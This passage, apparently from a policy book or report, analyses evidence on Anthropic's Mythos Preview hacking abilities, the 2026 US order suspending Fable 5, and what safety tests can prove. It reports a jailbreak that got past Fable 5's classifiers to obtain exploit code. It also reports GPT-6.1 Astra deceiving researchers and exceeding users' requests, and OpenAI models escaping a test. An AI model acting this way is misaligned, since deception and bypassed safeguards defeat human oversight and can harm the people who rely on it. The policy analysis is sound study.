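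In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The analysis was independent, but some of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

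Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious new flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model.

Some of the best evidence came from Mozilla, which had to repair the flaws. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a post in which Mozilla wrote that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from its earlier work with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had early access to the model, so it was not a neutral judge, but it knows its own code and had to spend its engineers' time on every fix. But Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not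 have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices, were much less impressed. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and they had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later community effort led to fixes for 18 more flaws, including one that was 25 years old.

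The results from Firefox and curl are compatible. A new tool will find many flaws in a program that nobody has searched as thoroughly before, and few in one that similar tools have already searched. Neither result is much evidence about exploits, where Epoch found the larger jump.

### What rested on the company's word

No outsider has published a check of the claim about every major operating system and browser, or repeated the experiment with 181 exploits. Carlini and colleagues could describe fewer than 1% of the flaws, because maintainers had not yet repaired the rest, and they acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". Instead, they published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the unreleased reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its hash to check that the company has not rewritten it. Until then, no outsider can tell whether the flaw it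 describes is real.

Anthropic's estimate of how serious the flaws were has changed. In April, contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed that 62% were that serious. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical are that serious.

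Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard that covers Mythos Preview and its other Claude models. By November 2, the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Six security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of these, about a sixth, and judged 94% of those they reviewed to be real. That 94% includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, most without an outside review, and knew of repairs for 629.

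Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, gave a less favourable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had used only two of them. He also counted just 217 repairs. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this differs from the figure of 629. Anthropic's detailed ledger lists 217 findings as "fixed", while maintainers have released repairs for 629. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products.

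Garrity's figures are a serious criticism of Glasswing as a repair programme. Anthropic itself says that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. The figures are weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is. Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was keeping most of the flaws secret until someone repaired them, so one would expect few attacks whether or not the model was dangerous. The slow repairs strengthen the case for caution, since an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are repaired.

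### Reasons to disbelieve

Stenberg called the April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), and Garrity wondered whether it was an overhyped marketing campaign. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its model too powerful to release is also advertising the model's power. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, which is some evidence of sincerity, but only about two months later it released a successor, Claude Mythos 5. (That model and Claude Fable 5 soon became the subject of a US government order.) It is also unclear whether fear is good for business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that people in the industry regard public worry about AI as a publicity problem that needs "better marketing". Fear could still help one company while hurting the industry.

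Yann LeCun, who had said that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI, was blunter. The Times of India's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's* quotes his post: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He had attacked Amodei before. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports his view that Amodei warns about AI while building it either because he is dishonest or morally corrupt, or because he has a superiority complex. Even if one of these explanations were true, it would account only for Anthropic's announcement, not for a British government institute having watched the model take over a simulated network.

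In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but objected to the secrecy. He found something "fishy" in the data and called Anthropic's attitude of "trust us" a big problem. Anthropic was following the software industry's usual practice of keeping a new flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. Publishing the details earlier would have helped attackers exploit the flaws. But a tester bound by confidentiality could examine a random sample of the unpublished reports and announce how many were real.

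LeCun was responding to a claim by AISLE, a security company with a rival product. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small, cheap open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when AISLE showed them the flaws from Anthropic's announcement. In his view, the system experts build around a model matters more than the model. But AISLE had given the small models the relevant piece of code, often with hints. A participant in an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compared this to telling a needle from a single straw when the hard part is searching the haystack. The participant added that the models had recognised the flaw in all 18 trials where it was present, but had also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials where there was none. At that rate, a search through 1,000 pieces of code with one flaw would flag the right piece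 along with 666 wrong ones.

In another discussion, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort answered that this confused a toy experiment with AISLE's full system, which had found new flaws in curl, OpenSSL and other hardened programs. Those findings are better evidence than the toy experiment, and they fit Epoch's view that AI was already good at finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to match Anthropic's results with public models, and notes that both attempts left open whether Mythos Preview was better at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

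Others pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, without a catastrophe. According to Epoch, some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models came close to the maximum score. Harder tests showed a large gap between the two models.

If cheaper models can do what Mythos Preview can, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic said. That would weaken the case for holding back Mythos Preview in particular, since withholding one of several equivalent models achieves little, but strengthen the case for testing the others. It would be a bigger problem for supporters of a compute threshold, because a small model inside a well-designed system might stay below the threshold. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher later used Kimi K3, a Chinese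 open-weight model, to find new vulnerabilities in real software.

### How much a seller's word is worth

Most of these critics were judging an announcement rather than a bill. Someone who favours a danger-first rule could still use their doubts to argue that nobody has met the burden of proof, because the only evidence of danger comes from the company selling the product.

Some invented numbers illustrate the strength of that argument. Before the announcement, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can do what Anthropic describes. A disinterested expert would announce such an ability 90% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The expert's announcement should therefore raise the observer's estimate to about 82%. A company that profits from attention might announce the ability 95% of the time if it were real and 50% of the time if it were not, so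 its announcement should raise the estimate only to about 32%.

The company's interest makes its claim much weaker evidence, but the claim still raises the estimate from 20% to 32%. The estimate would stay at 20% if the company were equally likely to make the claim whether it was true or false, and would fall only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false. Now an independent institute tests the model and finds a large jump, a result it would get 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The estimate rises from 32% to 79%, almost as high as if the disinterested expert had made the original claim.

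People who distrust Anthropic therefore have a good reason to want outside testing of its models. They can consistently oppose blocking a model on the company's word alone, but they can less easily oppose checking whether the company is right. The same distrust applies when a company says its model is safe. A developer may exaggerate a danger that makes its product look impressive and say little about one that would frighten customers, and an outside tester could catch both.

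Opponents of mandates can point out that UK AISI tested Mythos Preview without any law requiring it. But Anthropic chose to allow the test, and the institute had failed to get some other developers' models after the voluntary promises of 2023. A developer with something to hide is most likely to refuse testing.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

Anthropic's position changed within months. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing and for a government power to block releases. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to leave most enforcement until after a catastrophe.

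Amodei still thinks the earlier position was right at the time. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or get out of control, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says this happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. Laws are much harder to change than company policies, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 instead.

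Mythos Preview was the main change, by his account. He says it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of national strategic importance. That claim is stronger than the outside evidence from that spring, which showed a large advance in building exploits and successful attacks on weakly defended simulated networks. He also cites nothing that a disclosure law had brought to light. The evidence that persuaded him came from his own company's tests, so another company with the same results could have said nothing until it released its model. Waiting also had a drawback, since he worries that the policies now under discussion are at least a year behind the technology.

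He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model or deter its deployment only over these four risks, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the same four areas. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay.

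Amodei describes the government's power to block models in two ways that put the burden of proof on different sides. He first compares AI models to aircraft and says the government should block them if they "do not meet high standards of safety", which would keep a model off the market until it passes. In his list of proposals, the government may act if it determines, with the help of the third party's assessment, that the model presents unacceptable risks, so a model can go on sale unless the government reaches a finding against it. If testers can say only that the chance of a biological catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the government would block the model under the first version and probably allow it under the second.

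Amodei has an interest here too, since Anthropic can afford the tests and a smaller competitor might find them a burden. But the proposal would let outsiders check Anthropic's claims, and a company that relied on false alarms would have reason to avoid such checks.

### From hacking to biology

Amodei writes that "the risks are clearly here", but he is much less certain about three of his four areas. He says biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". For automated research, he cites initial internal data from Anthropic. A reader could accept everything about Mythos Preview and still question how much it proves about these other dangers.

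Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack. If general improvements in reasoning produced a sudden jump in one dangerous skill, they could do the same in another, and nobody would know without testing for it. But hacking suits an AI model unusually well. The model gets immediate feedback when an exploit works, and a thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and manual skill, and an experiment may take days and fail for reasons that no textbook mentions. A jump in hacking ability is therefore a poor guide to when a similar jump in biology will come, or how large it will be.

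The possible harm is greater in biology, where Amodei notes that attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. A company can update its software within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. This justifies looking for the danger on weaker evidence than we would require for cyberattacks. Anthropic found in September that a later model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. That finding is more direct support than anything about Mythos Preview, although it also comes from the company's own report.

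The best evidence for loss of control came a month after the essay, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Automated research is the hardest case. Faster research harms nobody by itself, but Amodei includes it because it could bring the other dangers sooner. Testers could measure how much a model speeds up research, but the government would have to decide how much is too much, and Amodei suggests no limit.

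Mythos Preview showed that a dangerous skill can appear without anyone aiming for it, which is enough to justify testing in all four areas but not blocking a model in all four. To block a model over biological weapons, a government would need a finding about what that model can do in biology, and the 181 Firefox exploits are not evidence of that.

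## Voluntary tests and an emergency order: the United States in 2026

On June 10, 2026, Amodei published his call for a legal power to block unsafe models. Two days later, with no such law in place, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. At the time, no federal rule required a developer to test a frontier model or show it to the government.

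### Tests a company could decline

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers could still release a model whatever the results were. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that President Trump discarded this scheme in January 2025, and points out that it was designed to reveal the kind of risk his officials were reacting to by June 2026.

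After the repeal, the government relied on agreements between developers and CAISI. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. They let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, and NIST says they also support testing in classified settings. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can still decline to change its model.

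*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reported that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had uncovered vulnerabilities, which the companies then fixed. So voluntary testing can make models safer when the developer wants to know about their flaws. Carvao also warned that without legal limits, deadlines and a right of appeal, a safety review can gradually become a licensing regime.

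Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 that set up a broader procedure, which was voluntary in the leaked draft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system in which companies could submit models up to 90 days before release. Some coverage described the procedure as compulsory, including Quartz (2026), which reported that developers "would be required" to give officials access before release.

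The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI czar until March, had called him that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied him. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted". Doomers are people who expect AI to end in disaster.

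According to Kahn, who cites Politico, Sacks worried that voluntary vetting would act as licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. His worry about licensing had some basis. The week before, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the FDA's approval of drugs, and the White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked him for it.

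On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order after all. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the draft had set the period at 90 days. A company could refuse to ask, give access or wait. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", whereas Adam Thierer, the defender of permissionless innovation, called its voluntary status a fiction.

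The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests cover cyberattacks, so biological weapons and loss of control fall outside them. The White House also decided not to publish the framework. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published one. But companies outside the group can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

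At the White House on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted a set of standards called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

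A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment, but nobody has described a legal penalty. Auditing a company's controls is also different from testing a model, so an auditor could find that a company had followed all its own procedures without learning whether its next model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a particular company that it needs a licence.

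The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The main evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the method, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* stresses that this claim comes from anonymous sources.

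Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It therefore argued that Fable 5 added no danger beyond that of models already on sale, which is a claim about marginal risk.

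Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on June 30, after running the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

Anthropic's filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check for dangerous requests and answers. The company said it had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filters would still be some distance from anything dangerous. In its view, Amazon's method reached only this margin.

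On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic promised to search for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. It had also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

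### How strong was the evidence?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives the government's best argument in *AISN #75*. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. The case for selling Fable 5 therefore depended on safeguards that the government had just learned could be bypassed.

Officials could also point out that they didn't yet know how far the method would go. The product had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government could lift a suspension later, but the harm from an attack on a hospital's computers may be impossible to undo. A government that believes a working bypass is spreading may reasonably stop access for a few days on evidence that would not justify a permanent ban.

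That argument gets weaker as the days pass, because someone can check the evidence. The obvious check was to give the same code to less capable models, and Anthropic had done a first version of this by the evening of the order. If the results were as Anthropic described them, the demonstration was poor evidence of a special danger. But those results did not rule out that the same trick would work on a harder and more harmful task, so testers also needed to try that.

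Anthropic reported that outside testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion, and the public record contains much less from the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department.

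Anthropic warned that if other developers had to meet the same standard, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The warning is plausible if a model failed the standard whenever anyone found even a narrow bypass of its safeguards. Suppose ten outside teams each have a 20% chance of finding one in a model's first month. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If only two such teams attack the model, the chance falls to 36%, although its safeguards are no better. Such a standard would penalise the developers whose models attract the most scrutiny, and a company might respond by discouraging outside testing.

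A better standard would ask what a bypass allows someone to do. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale based on four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

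Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale could have made the June dispute much shorter, but every developer benefits from a scale that makes its own failures look minor. A government that used such a scale would need an independent body to decide which scores justify a suspension.

### Export law as a safety law

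The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export controls, because the department had applied laws governing transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. When a customer in France sends Fable 5 a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. The government could argue that some answers, such as a working exploit, are themselves sensitive technology, but the order covered every answer, including harmless ones.

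Because the order relied on export law, it restricted only foreigners, even though the jailbreak worked just as well for American criminals. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the jailbreak. Allied governments lost a tool that many were using to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", since the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. A law written for model safety could have allowed a narrower response, such as ordering Anthropic to block the jailbreak within a few days.

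The June 2 executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, but this did not protect Anthropic. The disclaimer means only that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under a different law ten days later without formally contradicting the president. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

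In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers approved by the government. Wingrove and Metz describe this as a release made under pressure. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force its main rival's best models offline.

### An unknown burden of proof

Before June 12, a developer could release a model without anyone's approval unless an existing law prevented it. The letter reversed this default for two models, which had to stay off the market until Anthropic satisfied the department.

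A danger-first rule would have required officials to show that Fable 5 was dangerous before they restricted it, while under a safety-first rule Anthropic would have had to show before the launch that the risk was acceptable under a published standard. In June, the government acted on evidence that Anthropic disputed, and the company then had to argue for the release of a product it was already selling. No published rule specified which test would settle the matter, how long the suspension could last or who would hear an appeal. Senior Anthropic executives went to Washington to negotiate. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to ask for a model's withdrawal where this is necessary and appropriate, which is a loose test but at least one set out in advance.

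Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it either. The government had helped test the safeguards, but voluntary testing has no rule for what a developer gains from a good result. A developer could reasonably conclude that sharing a model with the government takes time and brings no protection, which gives it little reason to take part in a system that depends on consent.

### What each side takes from June

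Supporters of a testing mandate argue that a frightened government will act whether or not it has suitable rules, so the choice is between a procedure that Congress has debated and one that officials invent in a hurry. Frazier and Rozenshtein made this argument on May 26, after the cancelled signing. They predicted that the White House would respond to a serious AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together quickly, and called this "a recipe for overreach". The Fable order came 17 days later. Anthropic, though it was the order's target, repeated in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

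The supporters' argument is strong, but it justifies more than a test before release. Testers had spent weeks on Fable 5 before its launch, but the government learned of the bypass only afterward. The same could happen under a mandate. To prevent another June 12, a law would also need rules for handling new evidence about a model that has passed.

Opponents think the government stretched an export law to cover ordinary use of a product, and they doubt that a broader law would restrain it. Legal doubts and industry complaints may have helped end the suspension, but the legal doubts would disappear if Congress gave officials clear authority to block models. Thierer thought Anthropic had invited such controls by asking for regulation, but he still called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Yann LeCun was less sympathetic and wrote "One reaps what one sows" about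 Amodei.

Favouritism is part of this worry. Anthropic was already in a feud with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks broke down. In May, Kahn reported that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5, a nearly equal model, had not received the same scrutiny. These events don't show that the June order was retaliation, since the Amazon report provides another explanation and OpenAI soon faced limits too. But outsiders can't tell whether officials are acting on security concerns or a grudge when those officials don't have to state their evidence or apply a common standard.

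Opponents are right that a mandate could add to the government's power without making it more predictable. If Congress created a testing agency but left the export route open, a developer could pass every required test and still be ordered to suspend its model. But defeating the mandate would also leave that route open. A law could close it by making its own procedure the only way to suspend a model on safety grounds. For example, the law might let officials stop access for a week on credible new evidence, then require them to restore it unless an independent tester confirmed the danger. The government would have a clear emergency power but would bear the burden of proof once the week was over.

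### Sacks's "Trojan horse"

Sacks repeated and broadened his May warning on the *All-In* podcast on August 21. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes him describing the plans as a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the self-regulator for American brokers. He expected the industry to begin with voluntary standards and pre-release tests, and lawmakers to make them compulsory later. Regulators could then apply the same requirements to open and closed models. He feared this could shut off open models, which nobody can monitor centrally or withdraw.

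Some later events support him. The September accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing that autumn, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did the same on December 8. AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Smith wanted an agency with powers like those of the FDA and thought self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous. Sacks was also right that an officially voluntary measure can be hard to refuse, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests.

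But the Commerce Department issued its emergency order, the most coercive act of the year, on June 12, before the voluntary framework existed, and it used an unrelated power. Voluntary testing therefore did not cause the order. If anything, the lack of a settled voluntary procedure made it more likely. Anthropic made its voluntary commitments afterward. To get its models back, the company agreed to help with standards, report malicious activity, and give the government expanded early access to future models. The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) reported on July 2, a day after Fable 5 returned, that officials were negotiating standards with the industry.

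The longer history doesn't show steady movement towards compulsion either. The 2023 reporting duty was compulsory, and Trump ended it without replacing it. His May draft offered a review of up to 90 days, shortened to 30 in June. By early December, Smith was still asking Congress to require tests. It also isn't clear that voluntary programmes created the demand for a mandate. Smith had called for a licensing agency in 2023, and Amodei said he changed his mind mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do.

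Many supporters of voluntary tests say openly that they want a law, whereas a Trojan horse hides its purpose. If a few years of voluntary tests show that they find serious flaws at a reasonable cost, that is a good reason to require them. If the tests prove slow and useless, opponents will have better evidence against a requirement than they have now. Sacks's prediction counts against voluntary tests only if officials would make them compulsory regardless of the results.

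His point about open models is stronger, because it concerns what a mandate would contain. A rule that required every developer to monitor users and withdraw a faulty model would ban open models without mentioning them. Congress could instead require all developers to test for the same dangers and let those with harmless results publish their weights. An open model that failed would still face obstacles to release, as it would have under SB 1047. A ban would also do little to limit foreign models. Axios reported in June that Chinese developers were still releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced the findings behind the Fable order.

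## What a test result can prove: three cases

A rule that lets developers release any model with harmless test results needs tests that can tell harmless models from dangerous ones. So does a rule that requires officials to show that a model is dangerous, because they will usually need a test to do it. But tests of frontier models often don't settle whether a model is dangerous, partly for statistical reasons and partly because they measure something other than the danger itself.

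### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose testers pick 10,000 dangerous requests at random from those that users might make, and the model refuses them all. With the usual 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. At that rate, if users made a million such requests a month, about 300 of them could succeed.

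If *n* trials produce no failures, they rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. An automated test of refusals can run that many, but a test that needs people in a laboratory cannot. This upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker does not choose requests at random, and may reword one until the model answers.

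A test can also mislead because it makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test fails 80% of the dangerous models and, wrongly, 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Fail | 40 | 95 | 30% |

A pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.2%, and a fail raises it to 30%. A fail would therefore not be enough for officials who had to show that a model was more likely dangerous than not, and a pass would not be enough for a developer who had to show that the chance of danger was below 1 in 1,000.

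A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the two tests are equally accurate, a model that fails both has a 77% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes both has a chance of about 0.3%. This is a good argument for an independent evaluator with its own methods, because one that repeats the developer's tests will probably repeat the developer's mistakes.

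The starting figure of 5% matters as much as the quality of the test. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a model that failed the first test would still have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. People who start with different estimates of how likely a model is to be dangerous can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to stop one that fails the test.

### A failed test: GPT-6.1 Astra

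OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. People expected the new model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

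Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking with them. Gangwar adds that it reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical hacking ability, with the stronger safeguards that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes. The difference makes some sense, because a filter can block a user who asks for help with an attack, but it is harder to design one for a model that misleads an honest user about an ordinary task.

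The failed tests do not prove that GPT-6.1 Astra would have done serious harm. OpenAI did not need that proof, because its model had missed the bar it set under its own safety-first rule. If the result was a false alarm, it was probably a fairly small setback, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A failed test is a much bigger setback when the model has no replacement on the way.

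Opponents of mandates can fairly cite this case. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, understood the results and gave up a planned release, though no law required them to. A legal duty to test would not have revealed anything the company had missed.

But OpenAI also chose the threshold, and could lower it if a competitor got ahead. A company that badly needed revenue could have released a model with the same results. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, because "high levels of deception" could mean deception in one task in ten or one in a thousand.

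A law could also have made more of the evidence public in this case, which people found out about through a newspaper. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, so a company that cancels a release may never have to publish the results that led it to cancel. Other developers could learn a lot from those results, because they may be training models in similar ways.

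Cancelling a release doesn't determine what happens to the model inside the company either. According to Ray, Jain wanted safe development inside OpenAI as well as safe products for its customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, is narrower. It covers released models, but covers models used internally only in some cases.

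### A test that found little: 153 novices in a laboratory

Many tests of biological risk grade a model's answers to questions. These tests measure the model's knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use its advice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the latter directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

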